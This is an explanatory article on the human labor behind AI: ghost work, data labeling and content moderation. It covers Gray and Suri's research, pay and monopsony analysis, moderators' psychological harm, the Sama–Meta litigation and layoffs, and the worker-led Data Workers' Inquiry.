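# Ghost work and the research on the people who label data and moderate content for AI

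## What ghost work is and how it is organized

Ghost work is paid human labor that companies assign and manage through software, and that a product's users mistake for automation or never notice. Ghost workers label the pictures that image-recognition systems learn from, judge whether posts break a website's rules, or step in when an automated service cannot decide. The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both researchers at Microsoft, introduced the term in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. Other researchers have studied many of the same workers but use other names for the work, often "data work", and some of them think "ghost work" covers too much.

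Gray and Suri (2019) illustrate ghost work with an imagined identity check, based on time they spent with workers who do such tasks. An Uber driver in Chicago, Sam, has shaved off his beard, and the selfie he takes for Uber no longer matches the photo on file. Uber's software suspends his account and sends both photos to CrowdFlower, a labor platform, which is a website that hands out tasks to people it usually treats as independent contractors. Ayesha, a woman in Hyderabad, claims the task and has a limited time to compare the faces. She clicks "okay", and Sam can pick up his passenger. Uber pays someone else, again through CrowdFlower, to review her answer. If it meets a preset standard, she is paid within minutes. If it doesn't, or if she runs out of time, she earns nothing and has no real way to complain. Uber pays for the work, but nobody employs Ayesha. Gray and Suri estimate that such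 checks occur in about one in every hundred Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day.

The researchers met Kala, a 43-year-old in Bangalore with a degree in electrical engineering. She does tasks for Microsoft on its in-house site, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), but there is an extra intermediary, an outsourcing company that supplies the site with workers. Kala logs on from a corner of her bedroom, reads a phrase, decides whether it contains adult content (her teenage sons help with the slang) and clicks to send her answer to Microsoft.

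Both chains rest on an application programming interface, or API, a fixed set of instructions through which one program can call on another. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in late 2005, let programs call on people too. A programmer could write code that posted a task, collected a stranger's answer and paid for it. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes how "requesters" posted surveys, AI training tasks, content moderation and government work, and approved workers picked them up. Kauffman and many others relied on the site as a full-time job.

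### Platforms and outsourcing firms

A technology company can get this kind of labor through a platform or an outsourcing firm, known in the trade as a BPO (business process outsourcing) firm. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. On a platform, the client posts an open call and strangers answer it from wherever they live. The client can refuse to pay for poor work but typically cannot send it back for correction. An outsourcing firm puts employees in an office under managers. When its quality checkers notice a case that the instructions do not cover, they report it to the client, who changes the instructions. An outsourcing firm costs more than a platform but offers better security, and its staff may stay for years. At Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya and Uganda where the team did its fieldwork in 2023, a large share of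 the workers had been there for at least three to five years.

Muldoon and colleagues also divide both kinds of supplier into generalists and AI specialists. They add technology companies' in-house platforms and in-house staff, for a total of six types. A single worker can fall under more than one type, since Kala's outsourcing company recruits for UHRS, which is an in-house platform.

An office job with a contract is more secure than an open call, but the contract is with the intermediary. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) described Sama as the middleman that provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. When a contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ended in 2026, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By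 November, Sama was liquidating its assets, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

### The paradox of automation's last mile

Gray and Suri think the need for these workers will last, for a reason they call the paradox of automation's last mile. The "last mile" is the gap that remains between human abilities and those of software. When Gray and Suri began their research in 2013, the people building these systems assumed that the labor that had trained the software would disappear once the software got things right.

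Gray and Suri argue that demand for human workers keeps coming back, even though each task is temporary. A system that learns from examples needs people to supply them. A search engine can find a "camelback couch" only after somebody has labeled a few hundred pictures of one, and Justin, a stay-at-home father who did such labeling, first had to look up what a camelback couch was. Once in use, the system also has to handle cases unlike its examples. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, Twitter needed people to judge in real time whether a hashtag about "binders full of women" was suddenly trending because of a hack, a glitch or genuine interest from users. Engineers use answers like these to improve the software, which then needs less of that kind of work. But they then take on something harder, and people are needed again for what the new product can't do. Large-scale content moderation,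 for instance, hardly existed as a problem until the web became mainstream. Gray and Suri find the same pattern in the nineteenth century, when textile mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to make by hand the shirt trimmings too delicate for the machines.

They conclude cautiously that nobody can be sure the last mile will ever be finished, and more boldly that the desire to eliminate human labor "always generates new tasks for humans". The historical cases support the cautious claim well enough, but past cases can't establish "always". We also can't infer from either claim how many people the new tasks will need, how much the work will pay, or whether it will go to the people who lost the old tasks.

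Events since 2019 make that last omission look important. In August 2026 Amazon announced that MTurk would close on September 30, and TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* linked the closure to AI taking over the kind of work people had done there, such as image tagging and transcription. Meanwhile, firms such as Mercor were paying lawyers, scientists and writers to produce training data, as the journalist Josh Dzieza documented in a feature that Longreads summarized. New tasks did appear, as the paradox predicts, but it is not clear that they would suit Justin.

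### How Gray and Suri did the research, and what they found

*Ghost Work* (2019) draws on five years of research in the United States and India, which Gray and Suri identify as the countries with the largest pools of on-demand labor. Their team interviewed more than 200 people, many of them at home as they worked, and ran dozens of behavioral experiments and network analyses. They report tens of thousands of survey responses, but their findings on why people do the work come from 1,729 surveys across four platforms. In spring 2014, they also asked MTurk workers where they were. The book's maps show 671 of them around New York and 53 around Charlotte, with each location shifted slightly for privacy.

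Gray and Suri studied four platforms, including MTurk and UHRS. The others were LeadGenius, a startup that finds sales leads for businesses, and Amara, a nonprofit site for captioning and translating video. They included LeadGenius and Amara partly because these platforms treat workers better, so the four are not a random sample of the industry. The team also did not study work inside the offices of an outsourcing firm like Sama.

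On every platform a small core of people did most of the work. Gray and Suri sort workers into "experimentalists", who try a task or two and often leave, "regulars", who fit some hours around other obligations, and "always-on" workers, who treat it as a full-time job. *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* attributes 80 percent of the tasks to the always-on group. This is best read as a rule of thumb, since the book presents it as a version of the 80/20 rule and says that the exact split varies. At Amara, 10 to 20 percent of the people did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A platform's membership is therefore a poor measure of its active workforce. Amara had more than 3,000 people on its on-demand team but paid about 350 in an average month.

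Money was the main motive for 46 to 71 percent of workers, depending on the platform. The rest had other main motives, such as learning a skill or controlling their own time. Some had few alternatives. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi who was paralyzed from the waist down in an accident, spent at least a year applying for jobs before turning to UHRS, where nobody could see the disability. Gray and Suri point out that the same anonymity that lets a requester forget a person is doing the work also makes it harder to discriminate against that person.

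Companies that hire in the ordinary way pay to recruit, train and keep their staff. Gray and Suri's main complaint is that platforms shift much of this burden to workers, as they found in their research. Joan, who worked on MTurk from Houston, had to keep refreshing the page to catch tasks before others did. Justin's research on couches was unpaid. Other workers lost their accounts and their final payment without explanation or any way to appeal. Unpaid effort lowers the effective hourly wage, which is earnings divided by all the hours the work takes.

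Workers coped by helping one another. The platforms were not designed to register this help, and their APIs handled workers as separate and interchangeable. Workers shared information about good and bad requesters, explained difficult tasks and kept each other awake while waiting for work to appear. About a quarter of MTurk workers had come to the site through a friend. Those who lasted, the regulars and the always-on, were those who could rely on others. Gray and Suri argue that businesses profit from these networks without knowing it.

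Several of the remedies Gray and Suri propose build on that finding. They want platforms to let workers communicate and collaborate, and workers to be able to carry their reputation from one site to another. They also want penalties for companies that misclassify or fail to pay people, and disclosure to consumers when a person has done the work. Gray went further in MIT Technology Review's *The AI gig economy is coming for you*, arguing that society should value people's availability, and that health care, paid time off and continuing education should not depend on having a particular employer. The book offers LeadGenius, which introduced a minimum wage, set hours and mentors, as a working model. The example is encouraging, but it is fairly close to ordinary employment and does not show that an open marketplace of MTurk's size could do the same. The law professor Matt Bodie, reviewing the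 book for Jotwell in 2019, found it frustratingly vague on the new legal category of employment it calls for. This gap matters because many labor protections depend on how the law classifies the worker.

### The 20 million and the 8 percent

The figures of 20 million workers and 8 percent of Americans are often cited with the book. Both come from Pew Research Center's *Gig Work, Online Selling and Home Sharing* (2016), a survey of US adults in which 8 percent said they had earned money in the past year by taking on a job or task through a digital platform. The 20 million figure is 8 percent of roughly 250 million adults.

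Pew's 8 percent, however, includes people who were not ghost workers, such as those who drove for ride-hailing services (2 percent of adults), delivered shopping or cleaned houses. Only 5 percent, or some 12.5 million people, had done online tasks, which ranged from IT work to filling in surveys. Pew counted anyone who had done at least one paid task in the year.

Gray and Suri first describe the 20 million accurately, as adults who earned money from tasks "distributed on demand", but some pages later they call the figure Pew's best estimate of the number "involved in ghost work". Microsoft's page for their book, *Ghost Work*, says that 8 percent of Americans have worked at least once in a "ghost economy", and a Kirkus review quoted on the authors' own site gives the figure as 20 million people worldwide, not 20 million Americans. Similarly, Pew found that 29 percent of gig workers of every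 kind had done a job and not received payment, but the reader's guide reports this as 30 percent of "those doing ghost work". Gray and Suri concede that no corroborating tally exists, and the number of ghost workers, in the United States or anywhere else, is unknown.

### Hard cases

Counting these workers is difficult partly because it requires deciding whom to include. Ghost work is work done by people who are hidden from view. Data work is defined by its purpose, and covers collecting, labeling, checking and moderating the data that AI systems learn from or act on. Content moderation is the task of reviewing what users post or what a model produces and deciding whether it breaks the rules. One person can be doing all three, but some work fits one of these terms and not another.

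GeekWire separated ghost work from gig jobs in which the customer meets the worker. Software assigns a ride-hailing driver's work and sets its terms, but the passenger can see who is driving. By that test, Ayesha is a ghost worker and Sam, the driver, is not. Gray has been less strict. In an interview with Greg Epstein, she mentioned the person who drives you to the airport together with the person who confirms the driver's identity.

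A salaried content moderator in an outsourcing office has a manager and a payslip, which Ayesha lacks, but is still doing ghost work, because the people scrolling through the cleaned-up feed never learn that the moderator exists. The moderator's decisions are also data work if they train or correct an automated filter, but not if they only remove posts. Muldoon and colleagues likewise exclude social media moderators whose work does not feed into AI production. Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* lists moderating among the tasks of data workers, though there too the purpose is to make data usable for training.

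Suppose a company pays a doctor well to grade a chatbot's medical answers. Evaluating a model's output is a central kind of data work, and it can be ghost work even when it is well paid. Gray told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that work arguably becomes ghost work when the product is sold on the premise that no humans are involved. This definition has the odd implication that the doctor would stop being a ghost worker if the company advertised its panel of doctors, even though the doctor's work would not change.

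The last case is someone solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to check that a visitor is human. Picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photos can produce labels for an AI system, and when it does, the visitor has done a few seconds of data work. It is not ghost work, because the visitor is not hired or paid and solves the puzzle only to enter the site.

### Is the term too broad?

Muldoon and colleagues think that "ghost work", like "microwork" and "crowdwork", obscures how differently companies organize this labor. Gray and Suri's book gives this criticism some support. It lists CloudFactory among the platforms that compete with CrowdFlower, while Muldoon and colleagues class the company as an outsourcing firm that trains its own workforce. Bodie noticed that the definition of ghost work sometimes includes all sorts of platform workers. Gray told The Next Web (2020) that almost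 every technology company has relied on ghost work, because almost every one has at some point hired a contractor online. The term is too broad to support much generalization. For example, what Gray and Suri learned from people working alone on MTurk may not hold in a Nairobi office, where colleagues sit side by side and the employer has legal duties toward them.

The best reply is Gray's explanation to the Council on Foreign Relations that the term refers to "not the work itself, but the work conditions", in which the consumer never sees the worker. In this sense, it can apply to several categories of employment without confusing them, much as "unsafe work" can describe jobs in both a mine and a kitchen.

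This seems right, but it does not support the 20 million figure or help anyone choose a remedy. A portable reputation would be of some use to people leaving MTurk, but of little use to a Sama employee being made redundant. The reply does identify a feature common to both cases. Neither Amazon, which closed the marketplace, nor Meta, whose contract ended, was legally the workers' employer.

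## Pay, harm and bargaining power

### Pay per hour worked

An hourly rate can make data work look better paid than it is, because the rate covers only paid hours. The effective hourly wage also counts the unpaid hours that workers spend searching for tasks, waiting for them or training.

The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Communications Workers of America, 2025). Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which works out to $435 a week. But 66 percent of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for this time. For a worker earning $435 a week, three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight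 would reduce it to $11.76.

The example combines separate medians, so it describes a plausible worker but not necessarily a typical one. Both results are above the federal minimum wage of $7.25 and below California's, which is over $16. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid. There is no register of US data workers from which to draw a random sample, and people who answer questions from a union and an advocacy group may be more dissatisfied than their colleagues. The percentages therefore can't be assumed to represent the whole workforce.

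An older and much lower figure, a median effective wage of about $2 an hour, still circulates. It comes from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara and colleagues, 2018), which analyzed logs of 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. Mechanical Turk has since closed, so the figure no longer describes current pay.

Some data workers in African outsourcing offices currently earn around $2 an hour. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 81 data workers, almost all of them content moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 58 who reported their pay, 42 earned $500 a month or less, against a Kenyan average of $590. Many also worked longer than their contracts required. Contracts set more than eight hours a day for 27 of 61 workers, but 38 of 62 worked more than eight. Someone who earns $400 a month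 for 22 eight-hour days makes $2.27 an hour, or $2.02 if they work nine hours a day.

The African Content Moderators Union sent the questionnaire through its own network, and five of the eight authors belong to the union. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were out of work when they answered. Pidoux and colleagues do not claim the sample is representative, and it probably overstates how unhappy current employees are.

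Many of the respondents had worked for Sama. Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that scores employers, assessed the company separately by interviewing 32 current and former workers. It confirmed that Sama paid more than the legal minimum wage, and on time, but workers said that correcting tasks, attending meetings and sitting through wellness sessions could go unpaid. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count these activities, and Fairwork awarded it the point for a minimum wage but not the point for a living wage. Sama had raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, but its calculation of food costs left out workers' dependents.

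Sama's overall Fairwork score fell from 5 out of 10 in 2023 to 3 in 2025. The 2023 score had rewarded commitments, but in 2025 Fairwork counted only what Sama had put into practice. Fairwork could not confirm seven of the earlier commitments, and confirmation was harder because Sama had not let the researchers visit its sites or survey the whole company. The lower score therefore does not show that conditions got worse, and Fairwork thought some had improved.

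AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that US data workers face conditions similar to those in the Global South. This overstates the similarity in pay, since $15 an hour is several times what most of the African respondents earned. The comparison is more convincing for unpaid time, which is reported both by people working from home in the United States and by those in supervised offices in Nairobi.

### Psychological harm

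Content moderators can spend whole shifts looking at violence and abuse. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists repeated exposure at work to graphic details of traumatic events, even through a screen, as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). So moderation plausibly injures some people, but it is harder to establish how many.

In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 200 moderators using standard questionnaires. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. The link was weaker among moderators with supportive colleagues. The study had no comparison group of people in other jobs, so it can't show how much of the distress comes from moderating. Exposure to the material may contribute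 to distress, but the researchers surveyed people only once, and people who are already distressed may find more of what they see distressing.

Pidoux and colleagues surveyed African workers. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. This survey had no comparison group either. A 2024 lawsuit alleged severe PTSD, depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators, according to Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce news site. Even if each diagnosis is correct, people who sue over an injury are not a representative sample of everyone who did the job.

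A better study would test moderators when they are hired and again a year later, and compare them with colleagues in the same building who label harmless images. Sama, for example, once employed both groups.

### Monopsony power

If the pay is low and the work can be harmful, why don't employers have to offer more? One answer is monopsony power, an employer's power to pay less than the work is worth to it because few workers leave when it cuts pay. In the simplest model,

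wage = value of the work × e / (1 + e)

where e, the elasticity of labor supply, is the percentage by which the amount of work on offer to an employer rises when it raises pay by 1 percent. If e is 4, the worker gets 80 percent of the value. If e is 0.1, the worker gets 9 percent.

The formula follows from assuming that the employer maximizes profit. Suppose each task is worth v to the employer, which pays w for it and keeps v − w. Raising pay by 1 percent brings in e percent more tasks, each yielding a profit of v − w, but the employer must also pay 1 percent more for the tasks it would have got anyway. It stops raising pay when the gain equals the cost, which happens when e(v − w) = w. Solving for w gives the formula.

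*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) put e at around 0.1 for MTurk. Siddharth Suri, who co-wrote *Ghost Work*, also worked on the paper. The working-paper version (2018) used records of about 645,000 batches of tasks from 2014 to 2017 to test whether better-paying tasks disappeared from the site faster. Such tasks may also be more pleasant or more difficult, so the team trained machine-learning models to predict both the reward and the time to completion from each task's description and other features, then compared the variation in each that the models had not predicted. A 1 percent higher reward was associated with only about a 0.08 percent shorter time to completion.

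The team also reanalyzed five experiments that had varied pay at random. In one, other researchers offered three groups of 600 workers 3, 4 or 5 cents to judge whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. At 3 cents, 357 accepted, compared with 371 at 5 cents, so a raise of two-thirds brought in 4 percent more workers. In another experiment, 68 of 131 workers accepted a brainstorming task that paid nothing. The workers in both experiments had already asked to hear about future tasks, which probably made them more eager than most, but the records of ordinary tasks gave similar elasticities.

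MTurk had many requesters, unlike the textbook case of monopsony, in which a town has only one employer. Dube and colleagues suggest that requesters still had power over pay because workers had trouble comparing tasks. Workers could not sort tasks by real hourly pay, and tasks differed in how long they took, how enjoyable they were and how reliably the requester paid. Workers also had no chance to bargain.

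Using their estimates and a fuller version of the formula, Dube and colleagues calculate that workers received less than 20 percent of the value of their work. The calculation assumes that requesters set pay to maximize profit, know how workers will respond, and offer everyone the same rate, and that e stays constant as pay changes. Real requesters may have just paid the customary few cents. Nobody measured what the tasks were worth to them, so the 20 percent comes from the model and is not an observed share. The evidence for a low e is much better than the evidence for any particular degree of underpayment, but it comes from one platform, and e could be quite different in an office in Nairobi.

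### Secrecy, contractor status and clients who leave

The formula leaves out other reasons workers can be in a weak position. Confidentiality agreements make it risky to compare conditions with people outside the firm or to complain in public. Of the 63 workers who told Pidoux and colleagues about their problems at work, 42 listed strict confidentiality agreements and 52 feared reprisal for speaking up.

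Platform workers classed as independent contractors also lack most of the legal protections that employees have. In the United States, contractors have no right to a minimum wage and no federal right to bargain collectively, and they may face antitrust claims if they agree on prices among themselves. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, scheduled final negotiations on a platform-work convention for June 2026. Such a convention can cover online workers, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. European Union member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive presumes employment where a platform directs and controls the work, but only for people working in the EU, which excludes labelers in countries such as India.

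The salaried staff of an outsourcing firm gain little from a presumption of employment, because they are already employees. They are vulnerable because their employer depends on clients who can leave. Fairwork found that Sama tied its fixed-term contracts to the length of client projects and, as of October 2025, gave no worker a permanent contract. Clients can also leave for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. After Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data supplier Scale AI, OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to cut ties, according to Fortune (2025). The deal had raised concerns that Meta would learn about its rivals' AI development.

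### Sama and Meta

According to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026), Meta first hired Sama in 2017. In 2019 Daniel Motaung led an attempt to unionize the Facebook moderators at Sama, and Sama fired him. According to TIME's reporting, which Vota cites, the dismissal letter said that his actions had put the relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Both explanations could be true, but the letter suggests that Sama was thinking about its client.

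Motaung sued both companies in Kenya. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in February 2023 the country's labor court refused to remove it from the case. Sama stopped moderating content that year, and moderators who had lost their jobs brought a second case. In June 2023 the labor court provisionally treated Meta as these moderators' primary employer, although their contracts were with Sama. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal held that Kenyan courts could hear both cases against Meta. It did not decide whether Meta had wronged anyone or owed compensation.

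The claims have continued to accumulate. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes a suit in which a worker accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the human rights organization The Oversight Lab called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. But when Fairwork published its assessment in 2025, Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labor violations, and 35 workers had gone to court to challenge the bill.

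The redundancies of April 2026 arose from a different dispute. In February, Sama workers said they had reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses that showed nudity, sex, bathroom use and bank cards. They said some of the people filmed did not know the glasses were recording. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists lawsuits and regulatory inquiries that followed these reports. Meta paused the work and then ended the contract. According to the website AI Directory, Meta said it did so because Sama did not meet its standards.

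On April 16 Sama issued the 1,108 redundancy notices. It told Capital FM that it had tried and failed to keep the work, which had supported a significant part of its Nairobi operations, and that changes in client programs were standard in the industry. The order of events is consistent with either retaliation against workers who spoke up or a client dropping a supplier after a privacy failure.

Citing a letter to creditors, Perrigo reported in TIME on November 9, 2026, that Sama was liquidating its assets. Sama attributed the liquidation to the lawsuits. They may well have contributed, but the company had also lost a major source of revenue seven months earlier, and an employer facing claims has a reason to blame the people making them. Whether Meta is responsible now matters more, because a worker who wins damages from Sama may have to compete with its other creditors for whatever is left,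 whereas Meta can afford to pay.

### Is the work better than the alternatives?

Defenders of the industry can point out that wages that look low from California may be good by local standards, and that workers choose these jobs. The evidence on this point is unusually strong for Sama. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) studied 1,115 young applicants to a ten-day Sama course in digital skills. They randomly assigned 548 to receive the training and a referral for a job at Sama, 286 to receive only the training, and 281 to receive neither.

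About two and a half years later, the people given training and a referral earned 37 percent more than the control group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower than the control group's 30 percent. Women's earnings rose by 60 percent and men's by 26 percent. The referred group also rated their lives about half a point higher on a ten-point scale. These averages cover the whole referred group, but only about half of them ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was presumably larger. Training without a referral produced no clear gain.

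Part of the gain came from longer hours. The referred group worked 22 percent more hours, so its average hourly earnings were only about 12 percent higher. The trial measured the effect of Sama jobs in general, such as tagging images, and did not isolate content moderation. It is good evidence that Sama's jobs were better than what these applicants would otherwise have found, but it does not show whether a moderator's wage makes up for the risk of trauma.

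In Egypt, data work on platforms is a reasonable supplement to other income but pays too little to replace a job. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that platform workers there averaged $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the national average of $1.01. But they averaged only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, and their monthly platform income of $59 was well below the minimum wage of about $147. Nearly half had another job.

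The usual reply is that a gain over unemployment does not show that the terms are fair. The monopsony model helps explain why. Suppose a worker's best alternative pays $1 an hour, the work is worth $10 an hour to the employer, and the job pays $2. The worker's income doubles and the employer keeps $8. A trial like the one in Nairobi measures the gain from $1 to $2, while people who call the pay unfair are comparing the $2 with the $10. Both comparisons can be correct, but an experiment cannot determine what division would be fair.

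Defenders also argue that demanding more could lead to job losses. In the monopsony model, pay can rise up to a point without reducing employment, because higher pay attracts more workers and each is still worth more to the employer than they are paid. But the model leaves out the client, who can move the contract to another firm or country. An outsourcing firm that raises wages on its own risks losing the contract, which is a reason to place obligations on the client too.

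Flexibility benefits many people who work from home, and the US workers in the AWU-CWA survey valued it. But a platform could pay people for time on call and still let them choose when to log on, so flexibility does not require unpaid waiting. It also does not apply to everyone, since more than half of the African workers who answered Pidoux and colleagues' question about where they worked had done the job entirely on site.

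Vota, who promoted this kind of work as a route out of poverty in 2011, raises a different problem with the Nairobi trial, which took place while Sama was hiring for a large client contract and workers were leaving one at a time. Former Sama employees in the trial still earned more than the control group, which suggests that their experience was useful elsewhere. The trial doesn't show whether this was still true in 2026, when 1,108 people with much the same skills lost their jobs at once.

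## The Data Workers' Inquiry and the organizing around it

The Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers as "community researchers" to investigate their own workplaces. The workers choose the research questions, whereas academics chose them in much of the other research on data work. The sociologist and computer scientist Milagros Miceli leads the project at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), together with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. DAIR is an independent institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

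### Why Miceli changed her approach

Miceli had studied data workers since 2018 and interviewed around 100 of them. She met young people labeling data in the slums of Buenos Aires, and Syrian refugees in Bulgaria labeling satellite images for drones. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* (Miceli, 2025), she recalls that the research won her awards and built her career, while the workers' conditions stayed the same. By mid-2023 she wanted a project in which workers would speak for themselves and could use the research to organize. Many funders lost interest when they realized workers could name the companies they accused. Gebru was the first to agree to help.

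Worker-led research can also leave conditions unchanged, and Miceli concedes that the project "didn't fix data work or change the AI industry". But it does change who gets paid and credited for the research.

The name comes from a questionnaire of 100 questions that Karl Marx published for French workers in 1880. He argued that only workers could fully describe their conditions, and he hoped that answering would prepare them to act together. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) adopts both ideas. Marx wrote the questions himself, but the project lets workers set them. This practice owes more to participatory action research, in which the people being studied help design the study and then use the results to change their situation.

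### The four phases of an inquiry

In the first phase, the team recruits community researchers, who must be data workers, on a platform or at an outsourcing firm, and already involved in organizing to some degree. Recruits discuss the risks with the team and sign a contract for 50 to 70 hours of work over two to three months, at €35 an hour. The rate is about what an entry-level academic researcher earns in Germany, and it was the most the team could afford. Most of the African workers who reported their pay to Pidoux and colleagues would have earned less in three months than the contract's total of €1,750 to €2,450. The pay is fair by the standards of the people running the project, but it is also a strong incentive to take a risk, so the team has to discuss the risks seriously with recruits.

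In the second phase, the workers learn research methods and data management, and each is paired with an adviser, usually someone they trust who speaks their language. They choose a question and then interview or survey their colleagues. Each worker controls a budget for paying interviewees and hiring illustrators or videographers.

The third phase is turning the findings into something other people can use, in a format the worker picks, such as a report, a comic or a documentary. If someone needs protection, the team changes names, blurs faces or distorts voices. A local lawyer reviews every work before publication.

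The last phase is publication and action. The worker keeps authorship and ownership, and a Creative Commons license lets anyone reuse the work with credit. The license is partly meant to let journalists draw on the published piece instead of asking workers for more interviews, which many workers find exploitative or retraumatizing. The team also supports any organizing the inquiry contributes to.

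Miceli and colleagues count 25 workers from ten countries and 21 works between 2023 and 2025. Other counts are lower. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Workers' Inquiry* page lists 15 co-researchers for the project, which it dates from August 2023 to November 2024. In May 2025, Miceli counted 16 published pieces, with eight more due that year. The project's own website, as revised in March 2026, lists 19 workers in six countries in one place and gives the number of countries as nine in another. These differences are most likely because parts of the pages are out of date. New pieces have also appeared since the paper, so 21 is not a current total.

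### What the inquiries found and led to

Three Facebook and Instagram moderators in Germany, employed by the outsourcing firm Telus Digital, adapted Marx's questionnaire to their job, adding questions about work-life balance and about making moderation a recognized profession. Omar, a Telus moderator profiled on the Data Workers' Inquiry's *The Team* page, says that without such recognition, years of moderating can look like a gap in a CV.

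The three used their questions to interview colleagues for a podcast. All of them had signed strict confidentiality agreements, and Miceli said in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories* (Dachwitz, 2024) that a Telus moderator in Essen had suffered retaliation the year before for testifying in the German parliament. The three still named Telus and Meta. They used pseudonyms, distorted their voices and spoke German, since their accents in English might have identified them. They belonged to the trade union ver.di, but they say in the podcast that it gave them no legal protection. Their demands became a letter to members of the European Parliament, which Miceli read aloud at a hearing.

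*The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (Ranta, 2024) is a zine that collects the stories of eight migrant women who moderated Meta's content at Sama in Nairobi. It begins with Botlhokwa Ranta's own story. She moved from South Africa in 2021, and two months later her sister died. The material she was moderating became unbearable, but by her account her supervisors refused to move her to other content because the team needed the hours. After Sama announced layoffs in January 2023, her baby daughter fell critically ill. Ranta then discovered that Sama had been deducting health-insurance contributions from her pay but had stopped passing them on three months after she arrived. She also writes that Sama would not buy foreign workers' tickets home unless they accepted its severance offer.

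A survey of pay would miss most of this, because a migrant who depends on one company for her wages, insurance and flight home is in a much weaker position than one would guess from her hourly rate.

Ranta's inquiry also had the clearest practical result. During it, she learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi, many with debts and expiring visas. She began organizing help, and the team started a fundraiser with Superrr, a Berlin nonprofit. The money paid for new passports and tickets home for 11 women.

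Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, has done data work for more than ten years. For her animated film, *Life of a Latin American Data Worker* (Fuentes, 2024), she consulted colleagues she knew through Facebook and WhatsApp groups, and they agreed to show the shortage of work, the lack of a set schedule and the poor pay. Tasks arrive at random, sometimes after weeks without any, so people who depend on them have to be available full-time. According to Miceli and colleagues, the group decided not to name the platforms, but Fuentes names Appen as her main one in the text accompanying the film. She and her colleagues also wrote a joint statement of demands, which became the basis of her testimony at the European Parliament.

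Michael Asia's essay *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, published in December 2025, describes a second job he took while working as a labeler at Sama. A company called New Media Services employed him as a "chat moderator," but he actually played invented characters in romantic and sexual chats with paying users, often running three to five at once. Several workers could share a character across shifts, so he had to read the earlier messages and carry on without the user noticing. He earned $0.05 per message, and each message had to reach a minimum length. To make $2 an hour, he would have needed to send 40 messages, or one every 90 seconds. He worked at night in the room where his wife and children slept, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from telling her what he was doing.

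Asia suspects that his messages were training AI companions, or that users believed he was one. The company never told him.

One of the newest inquiries is by Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile, who writes about how filming her own housework for companies to train robots has affected her. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, mentioned it in early December as newly published. Nothing connects Opazo to the data-labeling company Toloka, but its advertisement *AI Training Specialist (Egocentric Video)* (2026) is independent evidence that such work exists. Toloka was looking for people in Chile to strap a phone to their heads and record themselves doing chores. Demand for this footage may well grow. McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026), in *Robotics Is Coming for Workers' Data. It's Time for a National Response*, put investment in robotics startups at about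 $10 billion a quarter and argue that AI companies, having mostly scraped text and images from the internet, now want data from people at work.

### What this kind of research can establish

The inquiries are most useful for showing that a practice exists and how it works. Workers know about things that outsiders would not think to ask about, such as the handover between two people playing the same character. Colleagues may also tell them things they would not tell a visiting academic, particularly when bound by a confidentiality agreement.

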